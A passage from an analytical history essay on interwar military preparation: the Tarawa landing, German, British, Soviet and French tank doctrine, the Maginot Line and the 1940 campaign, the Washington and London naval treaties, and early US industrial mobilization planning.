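At Tarawa, the LVTs crawled over the reef, but there were only 125, enough for the first waves. The rest of the troops came in Higgins boats. According to Walker's article for Warfare History Network, experts predicted five feet of water over the reef, and the boats needed about four. Major Frank Holland, who had lived in the islands, warned that there would be less. TracesOfWar's *Battle of Tarawa* says that the tide rose only about 18 inches instead of the usual three to four feet. The boats stopped at the reef, and many men had to wade hundreds of yards under machine-gun fire.

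The battle of Tarawa lasted 76 hours. Alexander's *Across the Reef* gives American losses as 1,027 dead, 88 missing and 2,292 wounded, about 19 per cent of the Marines in the assault. Only 35 of the amphibious tractors (LVTs) survived. Almost all the Japanese died. The American losses shocked the public at home, because the Marines had suffered similar casualties at Guadalcanal, but over six months. Holland Smith later called the battle a mistake. Chester Nimitz, who had ordered it, disagreed. Aircraft from the captured airfields helped in the attack on the Marshalls.

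The historians Jeter Isely and Philip Crowl wrote that Tarawa proved American landing doctrine valid, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Central Pacific Drive* says the Pacific landings confirmed that it was basically sound. The case is strong for the organization of the landing but much weaker for the gunfire. Success also depended on using LVTs as assault vehicles, which had been only a secondary idea before the war. Alexander reports that everyone involved thought this had made the difference between victory and defeat. The Marines were also lucky that the Japanese did not launch a major counterattack on the first night, when the Americans held only a narrow strip of the island. The bombardment may have helped prevent one by cutting the defenders' telephone lines.

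The commanders quickly reported what had gone wrong and asked for slower, aimed gunfire over a longer period and at least 300 LVTs per division, with more armour and stronger engines. The Navy brought in special command ships because the radios on the battleship that had carried the commanders at Tarawa failed whenever its guns fired. It also formed teams of swimmers to examine reefs before a landing. Alexander traces that idea to Ellis, although Ellis's chapter on landings recommends reconnaissance from the air.

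The Americans attacked the Marshalls ten weeks after Tarawa. Ships and aircraft bombarded the main islands of Kwajalein Atoll for at least two days, with some battleships firing from close range. The troops then took the islands with fewer casualties than at Tarawa. The Japanese had also built many of their defences to face the ocean, but the Marines landed on Roi and Namur from the lagoon, and the Army landed on the narrow western end of Kwajalein Island.

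## Preparing for land war with tanks and fortifications

Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and France began the 1920s with much the same knowledge of tanks. A tank could cross trenches and survive machine-gun fire, but it could not hold ground, its crew saw very little, and a well-placed gun could destroy it. It needed infantry, artillery and engineers nearby, and in 1918 most of these moved on foot or behind horses. An army could slow its tanks to the infantry's pace, send them ahead alone, or put the other arms in wheeled and tracked vehicles to keep up.

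The French mostly kept their tanks with the infantry. Many British tank officers wanted tanks to advance alone, while a group of German officers wanted the other arms to move as fast as the tanks. The Soviet army built large tank forces both to support infantry and to attack far behind the front. Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940, and people have judged all four armies by that campaign ever since.

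### Seeckt's committees and the panzer divisions

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from having tanks, combat aircraft and heavy artillery. Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, set up 57 committees to study the war Germany had just lost. According to Murray, he wanted short studies of four questions: which situations no one had considered before the war, how well prewar ideas had dealt with them, what new guidelines had come from using new weapons, and which new problems still had no solution. The last question was perhaps the most valuable, because officers could use it to report what they did not know.

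In *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, Skinner, a US Army major, calls Germany the only major combatant to study the tactical and operational lessons of the First World War thoroughly. Murray identifies one other serious effort, by the headquarters of the American commander John Pershing. The British army did not appoint a committee to study them until 1932.

The German army's 1921 regulation on combined arms covered tanks, gas and close air support, although the Versailles treaty forbade the army all three. It also kept the methods of 1918, in which small groups went around strong points and junior commanders decided how to carry out their orders. The army was small and had France on one side and Poland on the other, so it had to move quickly. In early 1922 it held an exercise with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains. Seeckt, the army's commander, approved of the idea but wrote that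 much about the tactical use of vehicles was still unclear. He had the report on the exercise sent to every staff for use in lectures.

German officers had no tanks, so unlike the French they did not have to design their methods around the slow machines of 1918. But they could not learn how often a real tank would break down or how much fuel it would need from exercises with cars and plywood mock-ups. They learned some of this by secretly testing a few tanks in the Soviet Union.

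Mock tanks were good enough for practising command and movement. In 1931 Heinz Guderian, a staff officer who had worked with radio in the First World War, took over a motor transport battalion. He used dummy equipment to turn it into a miniature mechanized force, with one company each of motorcycles, armoured cars, tanks and antitank guns. He had already concluded that tanks would achieve little unless every arm in the formation could move with them, and he wanted a radio in every tank.

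Germany formed its first three panzer (armoured) divisions in 1935. Each had 561 tanks on paper, with motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and antitank guns. Their headquarters practised taking command of units from other arms at short notice. Tank crews learned to avoid enemy tanks where they could, or to lure them towards hidden antitank guns. Until 1940 most of the tanks were the Mark I, which had only machine guns, and the thinly armoured Mark II. Their main advantage was that they had radios and arrived early enough for the divisions to train with them for years before the war.

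Most German generals still saw the panzer division as a useful but specialized tool. After one exercise Gerd von Rundstedt, a future field marshal, told Guderian that it was "all nonsense". Other branches demanded vehicles too, and the army spread some among infantry and former cavalry units. But in September 1939 the six panzer divisions had 1,944 of the army's 3,195 tanks.

### How Britain lost its lead

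Britain was the first country to use tanks and had the boldest ideas about them. In 1918 Colonel J. F. C. Fuller planned an offensive in which fast tanks would drive through the front and attack the German headquarters. In 1927 the army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force, which had one battalion each of light tanks, medium tanks and machine guns, along with five batteries of motorized artillery and a company of engineers.

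The vehicles in the British trial of 1927 were a mixture of tracked and wheeled, old and experimental, and could move together only very slowly. The trial showed only that these vehicles were mismatched, but some tank officers concluded that the other arms did not belong in an armoured force, and turned to formations made up almost entirely of tanks. Guderian, who followed the British work closely, concluded that the other arms needed better vehicles.

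The War Office dissolved the force in 1928, partly to save money and partly because some senior officers opposed it. The army tried again in a 1934 exercise, combining a tank brigade with a partly mechanized infantry brigade under George Lindsay, who wanted a true mixed division. The units had trained too little, the commanders did not get along and the umpires imposed artificial restrictions. The exercise went so badly that Lindsay lost his influence.

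Conservative generals were only part of the problem. Many British battalions served in India and the Middle East, where the army needed large numbers of infantry and could not easily maintain heavy equipment. Units at home regularly changed places with them, so the army could not mechanize either group without considering the other. The Royal Air Force also gave little help. In 1922 the army asked for eight squadrons to work with its troops and got three. When some pilots practised attacks in support of tanks in 1926, the Air Ministry asked the army not to encourage them. Until the spring of 1939, the government did not plan for the army to fight a large land war in Europe.

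In December 1937 the army authorized a Mobile Division, made up mainly of cavalry regiments in light tanks and armoured cars. It was better suited to scouting than to fighting German armour. By then British designers were building slow, heavily armoured tanks for the infantry and fast, thinly armoured ones for everything else. Most carried a small gun with no high-explosive shell, so they had difficulty dealing with antitank guns. Britain had kept a lead in one important field, radio. Colonel Charles Broad's work in 1930–32 had led to tank radios with preset frequencies, but they cost so much that few tanks received them for years.

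### Deep battle and the purges

Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other Soviet officers worked out a method of attack called deep battle, which became official doctrine in the Field Regulations of 1936. Artillery would first suppress the defenders' guns on a narrow front. Tanks would follow close behind the shellfire, a few metres ahead of the infantry, crushing barbed wire and machine-gun posts. When the front broke, mobile groups of tanks, motorized troops or cavalry would drive through the gap towards headquarters, artillery and supply dumps. Aircraft and parachute troops would attack farther back at the same time, so that the defenders had no quiet area to form a new line.

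The Soviet Union also had the factories for this. Earl Ziemke, in his chapter of Millett and Murray's *On The Effectiveness Of Military Institutions* (1986), says the army had received 15,000 tanks by 1938. A mechanized corps of 1935 had nearly 350 tanks, with its own infantry and guns. But Soviet radios were unreliable, and few recruits had experience with engines. The army needed several more years of exercises to make such formations work.

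Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in June 1937. According to a Soviet account that Ziemke cites, the army lost three of its five marshals in the purge that followed, along with all its corps commanders, almost all its division and brigade commanders, and about half its regimental commanders. The survivors moved into jobs far above their experience. They also had good reason not to defend ideas associated with Tukhachevsky.

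### What observers saw in Spain

The Spanish Civil War of 1936–39 gave observers their first chance to see modern tanks in battle. Dmitri Pavlov, who commanded Soviet tanks there, came home convinced that large armoured formations would not work. The tanks' armour was too thin, they ran ahead of the infantry and artillery, and their Russian crews could not talk to the Spanish troops. Observers from several other armies also concluded that antitank guns now had the advantage.

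Guderian argued in 1937 that the war in Spain was not a real test of armoured forces because so few tanks had fought there. But German airmen used some obsolete fighters there to attack troops on the ground and found them very effective, which persuaded the Luftwaffe to give more attention to supporting the army. By 1939 it had several groups of Stuka dive bombers for this work.

Guderian's reading of the war in Spain helped his case for panzer divisions, and his later success does not show that it was unbiased. But anyone could have checked his point about numbers. In the action near Esquivias in October 1936 that shaped Pavlov's views, the Soviets had no more than fifty tanks and no chance of surprise. Deep battle required hundreds of tanks, with artillery, aircraft and infantry that had trained together. Pavlov generalized from a small and unusual sample, much as British officials did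 with the first casualty figures from Barcelona.

In July 1939 a commission under General Grigory Kulik met to review the Soviet tank force. Few supporters of large tank formations were still alive or free to speak. The next month Georgy Zhukov used nearly 900 tanks and other armoured vehicles to surround a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, on the border of Mongolia. The army disbanded its tank corps that November anyway and planned to replace them with 15 smaller motorized divisions. It had some evidence for this decision, since the corps had moved badly during the occupation of eastern Poland in September.

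After the fall of France, the Red Army again began forming mechanized corps, even larger than the old ones. Most were still short of vehicles, radios and trained crews when Germany attacked in June 1941. By 1944 Soviet forces were carrying out attacks much like those in the 1936 regulations. Tukhachevsky's group had foreseen the land war better than almost anyone, but the army had to relearn much of their method while fighting it.

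### Why the French fought methodically

The French army had money, open debate and experiments, as the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences points out in *The seeds of disaster* (2019), its article on a book by the American historian Robert Doughty. In his chapter of Millett and Murray, Doughty describes how the army used these advantages to perfect what it called the methodical battle. Infantry would advance one or two kilometres behind artillery fire, then halt while the gunners adjusted their aim. After four or five kilometres, the attack would pause while the guns moved forward. In a 1938 lecture, a general described a model attack in which 15 divisions had an objective only about seven and a half kilometres away.

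The French were this cautious partly because they had lost a great many men attacking machine guns in the First World War, and believed newer weapons had made attacks even deadlier. From 1928 a conscript served only one year. In a war, the army would split each active division among three new ones and fill them with reservists. Its generals did not think such troops could improvise, so senior commanders would plan every step. They also expected a long war, in which France had to avoid wasting men early.

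This system left the French badly prepared for surprises. From 1923 to 1939, according to Doughty, the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment because it expected battles slow enough for telephones and couriers. He considers French tanks as a whole equal or superior to German ones, apart from their range and some problems of command. In the heavy B-1 bis, one man had to command the tank and also aim and fire the turret gun. France had light mechanized divisions from the mid-1930s and used them as cavalry. It formed its first two armoured divisions only in January 1940.

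The French had too few antitank guns even by their own calculations. Planners assumed that the enemy would attack with at most 50 tanks per kilometre of front, and that stopping them would take ten guns per kilometre. A division normally had 58 guns for a front of about ten kilometres, little more than half what it needed, so its commander had to guess where the tanks would attack.

### What the Maginot Line was for

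The Maginot Line took its name from André Maginot, the war minister who secured the money for it. It was a series of concrete forts along the German border, with guns in steel turrets and living quarters deep underground. Passmore, in *What Was The Maginot Line?*, counts 19 large artillery forts and 32 smaller ones between Longuyon, near Luxembourg, and the Rhine. Machine-gun posts covered the river, and other forts blocked the passes from Italy.

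The forts were meant to stop a sudden attack while France called up its reserves, which took weeks. They also protected Alsace and Lorraine, which France had regained in 1918, and the iron, coal and factories near the border. Martin Alexander, a historian of Anglo-French military cooperation, stresses the loss of so many young men in the First World War. Politicians and generals alike preferred to rely on forts to defend the border rather than risk the lives of another generation. The line would also force Germany to attack through Belgium, and the French hoped to fight there rather than on their own soil.

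The French never meant the Maginot Line to run to the sea. They built only scattered works along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost and partly because Belgium, an ally until 1936, would have taken a wall there as a sign that France intended to abandon it. Like the base at Singapore, the line depended on mobile forces to complete the defence.

EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built* says the French parliament approved 2.9 billion francs for the line over four years in 1930, and that the cost had doubled by 1940. *La ligne Maginot*, a guide from the French military engineers' museum, also puts the total above 5 billion. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* puts the cost at over €7 billion in today's prices. Passmore converts the 170 million francs spent on Hackenberg, the largest fort, to €135 million. At that rate, 5 billion francs would be about €4 billion, so the Cardiff figure probably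 includes weapons or later work.

The original programme for the Maginot Line took only about a twentieth of France's defence budget each year, judging by the 13.4 billion francs spent on defence in 1933, though its share of the money for new equipment must have been larger. The encyclopedia article *Maginot Line* gives the usual view that the line was futile and that the money would have been better spent on tanks and aircraft. But more tanks would have helped little if the army had used them in the same way. Hughes (1971), in *To the Maginot Line*, rejects the idea that fortifying the border was a tragic mistake.

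The Maginot Line did most of what its builders intended. The main German attack went around it, and in the Alps the forts stopped the Italians. 1440 Review's *The Not-So-Great Wall Of France* (2021) says that 48 of the 53 positions on the German border were still undefeated at the armistice. On 19 May the Germans captured La Ferté, a small fort at the weak western end, and its entire garrison of more than 100 men died, so the Musée du Génie is wrong to say that the Germans took none of the forts by assault.

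The strongest criticism of the Maginot Line is the number of soldiers it tied up, not its cost. The French had built it to free men for use elsewhere, and its permanent crews numbered about 45,000. But according to Passmore, nearly half of France's two million front-line troops were serving on it at any time during the war.

### Where the French plan failed

The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected the Germans to come through central Belgium, as in 1914. On 10 May 1940 he sent his best troops and the British army forward to meet them. The main German force came farther south, through the hills and forests of the Ardennes.

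The French had put weaker troops there because they did not expect a large attack. A Small Wars Journal review of a book on the line says that the French and Belgians thought the Ardennes effectively impassable. Doughty writes, more precisely, that French planners thought a large force could cross but would need at least nine days, which would leave time to bring up reinforcements.

| Subject | What the French expected | What happened in May 1940 |
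|---|---|---|
| Main attack | Through central Belgium | Through the Ardennes |
| Crossing the Ardennes | At least nine days | Reached the Meuse on the third day and crossed it on the fourth |
| Reserves | Would arrive during those nine days | Too few, and too late |
| After a breakthrough | Defenders would form a new line behind the gap | German tanks reached the Channel a week after crossing the Meuse |

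Gamelin had few reserves to send because, before the attack, he had moved the Seventh Army, much of his central reserve, to the far northern end of the front so that it could race to Breda in the Netherlands. Winston Churchill recalled that when he asked Gamelin on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin answered that there was none. Doughty thinks the light mechanized divisions, which went into Belgium, might have been more useful in a counterattack at Sedan, where the Germans broke through.

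The troops already nearby reacted slowly. Local French commanders began preparing a counterattack with tanks on the evening of 13 May, when the Germans had infantry across the river but no tanks. The counterattack did not start until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing. According to a HistoryNet review of a German history of the campaign, German units usually acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. The Germans also had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators.

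Passmore argues that the advance into Belgium owed much to a rejection of purely defensive thinking, though historians often blame it on a "Maginot mentality", a belief in sitting behind walls. His argument is persuasive, because an army that wanted only to sit behind walls would have stayed in France and kept its reserve. But he also says that the weight of the Maginot Line within the army hampered the operation. The divisions behind the forts could have supplied the missing reserve, but Gamelin chose to leave most of them there.

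### How much the Germans foresaw

Germany's first plan for the campaign, drawn up in October 1939, sent the main attack through Belgium, roughly where Gamelin expected it. Erich von Manstein, a staff officer, argued for attacking through the Ardennes instead, but Hitler and the army adopted his idea only in February 1940. If Germany had attacked in autumn 1939, the Allied advance into Belgium might have looked like good planning. Manstein proposed the decisive idea only after the war had begun, so it cannot be evidence of interwar foresight.

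In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995, the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser (2013) argues that the outcome was open and presents both sides' armies and plans as basically sound. According to HistoryNet's review, he sees the attack as a gamble that a decent Allied performance should have stopped. About 41,000 German vehicles formed enormous traffic jams on a few narrow roads through the Ardennes, but Allied aircraft did little to them. Some German successes also depended on commanders ignoring their superiors. Erwin Rommel turned off his radio during one night advance so that nobody could call him back.

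Most German staff officers had expected something like the First World War again, and the speed of the victory surprised them too. The word *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war, then made the victory look like the result of a secret method. Frieser found that Germans had hardly used the term, and never in a precise sense. Airminded's *From knock-out blow to blitzkrieg* suggests that in Britain in 1938–39 the word meant something closer to the expected knock-out blow from the air.

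Not everyone wants to drop the word "blitzkrieg". Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues that the features the word describes were real, whatever we call them, and that German propaganda made the word itself part of the history. HistoryNet's reviewer remarks that Frieser's account of a fast, surprising armoured attack sounds much like blitzkrieg. The term seems harmless as a description of the fighting, but it misleads when people use it to mean that Germany had worked out such a campaign before the war.

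The interwar work gave Germany an army that could exploit an opportunity. It had radios, mixed divisions, and officers who went forward and made their own decisions. Seeckt's army had trained officers to do this long before Germany had tanks. After its light divisions did badly in Poland, the army converted all four into panzer divisions before May 1940. It still had only ten panzer divisions, and most of its infantry marched with horse-drawn supplies.

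### No plan for a long war

Seeckt's questions were mostly about how to fight battles. Murray says that the Germans had no interest in the strategic lessons of the First World War and repeated almost every strategic mistake they had made in it. When Britain and France declared war in September 1939, Germany had no plan for fighting them. Many of its staff officers saw no hope of winning a long war against enemies who controlled the seas and could draw on large empires. Frieser, quoted by HistoryNet, called the 1940 plan "the substitute for a strategic solution" that Germany's leaders had failed to find.

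France, by contrast, had prepared in detail for years of war production, but lost before most of these preparations could matter. Germany's quick victory did not end the war, because Britain fought on, but it convinced many German leaders that they had found a reliable way to win. In 1941 they expected to defeat the Soviet Union in a single campaign of a few months, and they had not prepared enough winter clothing, spare parts or replacements for a longer one. The German army was still fighting outside Moscow in December when the Soviets counterattacked.

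## Planning under the naval treaties

The leading navies worked under limits that their own governments negotiated, first at Washington in 1921–22 and then twice in London, whereas the victors of the First World War imposed the limits on the German army. The naval treaties limited the size of battle fleets and individual ships and restricted where a navy could build bases, and anyone planning a war in the Pacific had to plan around them.

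### What the treaties allowed

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference by naming the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) he wanted each country to scrap. He proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese battle fleets. The US Navy's General Board had wanted fleets about twice as large and protested without success, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*.

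Five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) banned new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Later ones could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons of capital ships. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers, far more than the others wanted, so the conference gave up on limiting their number and capped only their size, at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns (Naval Gazing, 2018).

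The London treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships and extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
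| Cruisers with 8-inch guns (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, not 60. They assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed at least one and a half times the defender's strength. A 70 per cent ratio would make the American fleet 1.43 times as strong as theirs, and a 60 per cent ratio would make it 1.67 times as strong. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how the navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on bases. American codebreakers had already learned from Tokyo's cables what terms he would accept.

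Article XIX of the treaty barred the United States from adding fortifications, naval bases or repair facilities in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians. Hawaii was exempt. So was Singapore, because the British part of the ban began about 400 miles east of it. Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa, Okinawa and several other island groups, but not for its main islands.

An American naval writer thought bases mattered far more than the ratio of fleet sizes. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) compares a fleet without a base to a gun whose target is out of range, however large the gun. The article predicts that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and that the Americans would need about three years to win back a base. Guam fell in three days in December 1941 and Manila in less than four weeks. American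 troops returned to Guam in July 1944.

### How Japan left

The 1930 treaty gave Japan almost 70 per cent of the American total in the smaller types, but only 60 per cent in 8-inch cruisers. The Americans agreed to finish their last three such cruisers slowly, so Japan would have 72 per cent in 1935 and would not fall to 60 per cent until 1938. Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval staff, still opposed the treaty. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi won the argument with the emperor's help, but a gunman shot him a few weeks later and he eventually died of the wound. Over the next few years, Kato's allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

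In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the 1922 treaty. Its delegates walked out of the second London conference in January 1936, when Britain and the United States refused to let it have an equal fleet. Dingman puts some of the blame on the British and American leaders, who no longer thought the system essential and did not attend. The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker agreement (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It limited the size of individual ships and required four months' notice before work began on one, but did not limit the total size of fleets. It also cut the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, provided that Japan agreed by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16.

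### Where the effort went

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control usually moves competition into areas the agreement leaves open. The naval treaties illustrate this well, because their definitions were so exact that designers could build right up to them.

| Rule | What it left open | What navies did |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap unfinished capital ships (1922) | Each navy could turn two into carriers of up to 33,000 tons | The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*; Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga* |
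| Cruisers no larger than 10,000 tons (1922) | Any number of them | Every major navy built cruisers of about that size |
| Limit on total carrier tonnage (1922) | Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count | Japan began the small *Ryujo*; the 1930 treaty closed the gap |
| Limit on 8-inch cruisers (1930) | A separate allowance for smaller guns | Japan and the United States built large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches |
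| Limit on destroyers (1930) | Warships of 600 tons or less did not count | Japan built heavily armed torpedo boats |

The most valuable of these openings was the clause that let navies turn unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. The U.S. Navy describes the encouragement to do so as perhaps unintended. The Americans used carriers converted under this clause in the mock attacks on Panama and Pearl Harbor.

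Two less prominent rules helped a navy that had to cross the Pacific. The treaty measured a ship's tonnage with its ammunition, food and fresh water aboard but without fuel, so designers could provide for a long voyage while adding little to the measured tonnage. It also exempted supply ships and troop transports that were not built to fight.

### Kuehn's argument about bases

John Kuehn, whose book on the General Board Pearlman reviewed, argues that Article XIX helped the US Navy because, without bases west of Hawaii, it had to design a fleet that could take its bases with it. In 1922 the board wrote a statement of naval policy that tied the fleet's design to the treaty, and the Navy distributed it throughout the fleet. In 1925 the Navy's senior officer, Admiral Edward Eberle, proposed to make up for the missing bases with modernized battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft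 and 10,000-ton cruisers.

The floating dry dock became one of the board's favourite projects. It takes in water until it sinks low enough for a damaged ship to enter, then pumps the water out and lifts the ship clear of the sea. With docks in a sheltered lagoon, the fleet would not have to send every torpedoed ship back to Pearl Harbor.

The Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* shows how little progress the Navy made on mobile dry docks before the war. The Navy studied them throughout the 1920s and got money for one in 1933. That dock, *ARD-1*, had its own power plant, workshops and quarters, but it could lift only 2,200 tons, enough for a destroyer. In 1935 the Navy obtained $10 million for a dock 1,027 feet long that could lift any ship in the fleet. Shipbuilders' bids were well above that, and the Navy dropped the project when it could not get more money.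 It had no money for a second small dock until November 1940.

Engineers also studied a large dock built in sections, which tugs could tow separately and crews could join at the destination. They could not finish the design because no practical joint was as strong as the Navy's ship designers demanded. Early in 1942 the designers accepted a weaker joint. Yards then built each section in 8 to 14 months, and ten sections could lift 90,000 tons. The first of these docks began work in the South Pacific around the end of 1943. The peacetime studies and the experience with *ARD-1* probably saved some time, but the Navy could just as easily have questioned the strength requirement in 1935.

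Kuehn claims that the treaty led the Navy to develop a blueprint for such a fleet, but says the Navy did not build most of the ships and systems before the war. The blueprint was also slow to affect the war plan. The Orange plan of 1924, two years after the treaty, still sent the fleet straight to Manila.

### How Japan made up for the ratio

Japan's officers expected the American fleet to come to them, and planned to reduce its numbers on the way. Submarines and aircraft from the central Pacific islands would sink some of its ships. Cruisers and destroyers would attack the rest with torpedoes at night, and the battleships would finish the battle in daylight. The long-range torpedoes that American intelligence missed were meant for the night attack. Kanji Kato, who commanded the fleet in the later 1920s, trained his crews so hard for it that in August 1927 a cruiser cut a destroyer in two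 during a night exercise, killing more than 100 men.

The treaties limited carriers but not naval aircraft that flew from land. After serving in the Japanese delegation in London in 1930, Isoroku Yamamoto returned to run the technical side of naval aviation and pressed for a long-range bomber that could carry a torpedo. The resulting aircraft first flew in 1935 and was one of the two types that sank *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*.

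The ratio explains some of these choices better than others. Japan favoured night torpedo attacks long before the treaty, and had opened its war with Russia with one in 1904. The 1922 article already mentions Japanese submarines that could cross the Pacific, spend a month off California and return without refuelling. The land-based bomber is the clearest case of a weapon developed because of the ratio, since Japan developed it after the limits and in direct response to them.

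Japan's officers also spent heavily on *Yamato* and its sister ship, hoping that size would make up for having fewer ships. Dingman reports the view that focusing on the treaty ratio and the decisive battle led them to neglect intelligence and the protection of merchant ships, a weakness that American submarines later exploited.

### Bad ships, cheating and closed yards

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* used 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance and left 69,000. The Navy planned to build five carriers of 13,800 tons each with the rest. It built the first, *Ranger*, at about 14,500 tons, but found it too slow and too lightly built for the Pacific, so it spent most of the war in the Atlantic. The next two, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, were much better at about 20,000 tons each. That left only enough tonnage for another small carrier, *Wasp*, which had little protection against torpedoes and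 sank after a submarine torpedoed it in September 1942.

The flying-deck cruiser was a stranger result. The 1930 treaty let each navy put landing decks on a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, which allowed the Americans eight ships of 10,000 tons. Designers drew a ship with guns at the front and a short flight deck behind them, but the Navy never built one. The ship's main attraction was that it did not count as a carrier, and a navy free to build more carriers would have had little reason to want it. Kuehn nevertheless treats the project as a sign of innovation.

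Japanese designers took greater risks. They put so many guns and torpedoes on their treaty-exempt torpedo boats that one, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing most of its crew. The navy then had to rebuild many other ships to make them stable.

Governments also broke or stretched the rules. Japan declared its *Mogami* cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their real size, and designed them so that they could later take 8-inch guns. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons, and the US Navy justified the 3,000 tons over the limit with a clause that let navies add protection against bombs and torpedoes to existing ships. Governments had to report the size of each new ship, but no one had the right to inspect the ships.

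The ban on new battleships also left specialized workers and machinery idle. The United States laid down no battleships between 1921 and October 1937. Cramp, a Philadelphia yard that had built several, was also hurt by a slump in merchant shipping. It closed in 1927 and reopened only in 1940. By 1938 Britain could not make enough armour for its new warships and ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

### Whether the treaties caused the innovation

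Pearlman thinks Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty made the US Navy stronger by 1941. Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known history of the Navy in the war, thought the country would have been better prepared if it had never signed a naval treaty.

Most of the ideas were older than the treaty. In 1904, eighteen years before Article XIX, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Movable Base* proposed a base with floating docks that could travel to the scene of operations. The U.S. Navy towed a large dock to the Philippines soon afterwards. By 1922, Britain had several carriers in service or under construction, Japan was building one, and the United States was finishing *Langley*.

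Kuehn's evidence is also selective. He told the interviewer Nelson that the book's coverage was "episodic, not comprehensive". Its three main examples are the modernized battleships, the floating docks and the flying-deck cruiser, and only the battleships were ready in any number by 1941. The carriers and long-range submarines would support his argument better.

The effects of tight budgets are harder to separate from those of the treaties, because both budget cuts and arms limits came from the postwar reaction against military spending, as Hone and Mandeles (1987) point out in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*. Some evidence comes from ships whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. The United States could build any number of destroyers, but it had a large wartime stock and laid down no new ones from 1921 to 1931. It could also build any number of 10,000-ton cruisers, but after Eberle's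 request Congress authorized eight and at first paid for only two. Lack of money alone would have pushed the Navy toward studies, games and improvements to old ships.

The treaty allowed Britain the same tonnage as the United States, but the British navy became more conservative. Dingman says the treaty prolonged British superiority and encouraged the admirals to rely on capital ships and Singapore. Because the same limit affected the two navies so differently, it cannot have been enough to produce innovation by itself. The Americans also had to cross an ocean without a base at the other end, and their officers were already working on how to do it through a war plan, a college and the fleet.

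The treaty probably helped American carriers most. Without it, the Navy would have wanted to complete its battlecruisers as battlecruisers, and the other powers would have tried to keep up. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, the result would have been a ruinous three-way battleship race by the mid-1920s. Congress might have stopped paying before then, but most of the money it did provide would have gone to battleships. The United States would still have built carriers, though probably later and smaller than *Lexington*.

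The ban in Article XIX mattered less than either side claims. NDU Press (2018) says that it denied the fleet infrastructure it needed for a long Pacific war, but even before 1922 Congress had shown little interest in paying for a major base at Guam. The ban expired at the end of 1936, yet in early 1939 the House of Representatives refused the Navy $5 million to improve Guam's harbour, although a board of officers had recommended a base there. Fifteen years under the ban may have made an undefended Guam seem normal. But if Congress would not have paid for the base anyway, the Navy would have needed its floating docks with or without the treaty. When the Japanese landed on Guam in December 1941, the garrison had fewer than 200 Marines and no gun larger than a machine gun.

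## Preparing industry for mobilization

Congress paid for so few weapons between the wars that American factories would have to make most of the weapons the military needed when war began or was close. This would require industrial mobilization, the conversion of a civilian economy to war production. The United States had tried it in 1917 with poor results, and from 1921 a small group of officers planned how to do it better.

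### The failure of 1917 and 1918

When the United States declared war in April 1917, the war in Europe was 32 months old and American factories had already filled large British and French orders. American troops still fought mostly with French and British weapons. Devine (2025), in *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning*, notes that only 143 of 10,000 field guns of 75-millimetre calibre reached the front, and that no American-made tanks did.

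In the First World War, the United States had plenty of factories, but nobody was responsible for deciding who should use them. The Army began the war with five supply bureaus and ended it with eight. Each placed its own orders and competed with the others, often for plants already full of Allied work. In 1918 the War Industries Board, a civilian agency under the financier Bernard Baruch, began to rank orders by urgency. According to the U.S. Army's history of the mobilization, the board forced the Army to settle its own priorities first, but never had enough data on what the forces needed or what industry could make.

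In the National Defense Act of 1920, Congress made the Assistant Secretary of War, a civilian, responsible for all Army buying and for planning industry's part in a future war. The chiefs of the supply branches now had to report to him on procurement.

### Offices, a college and a survey

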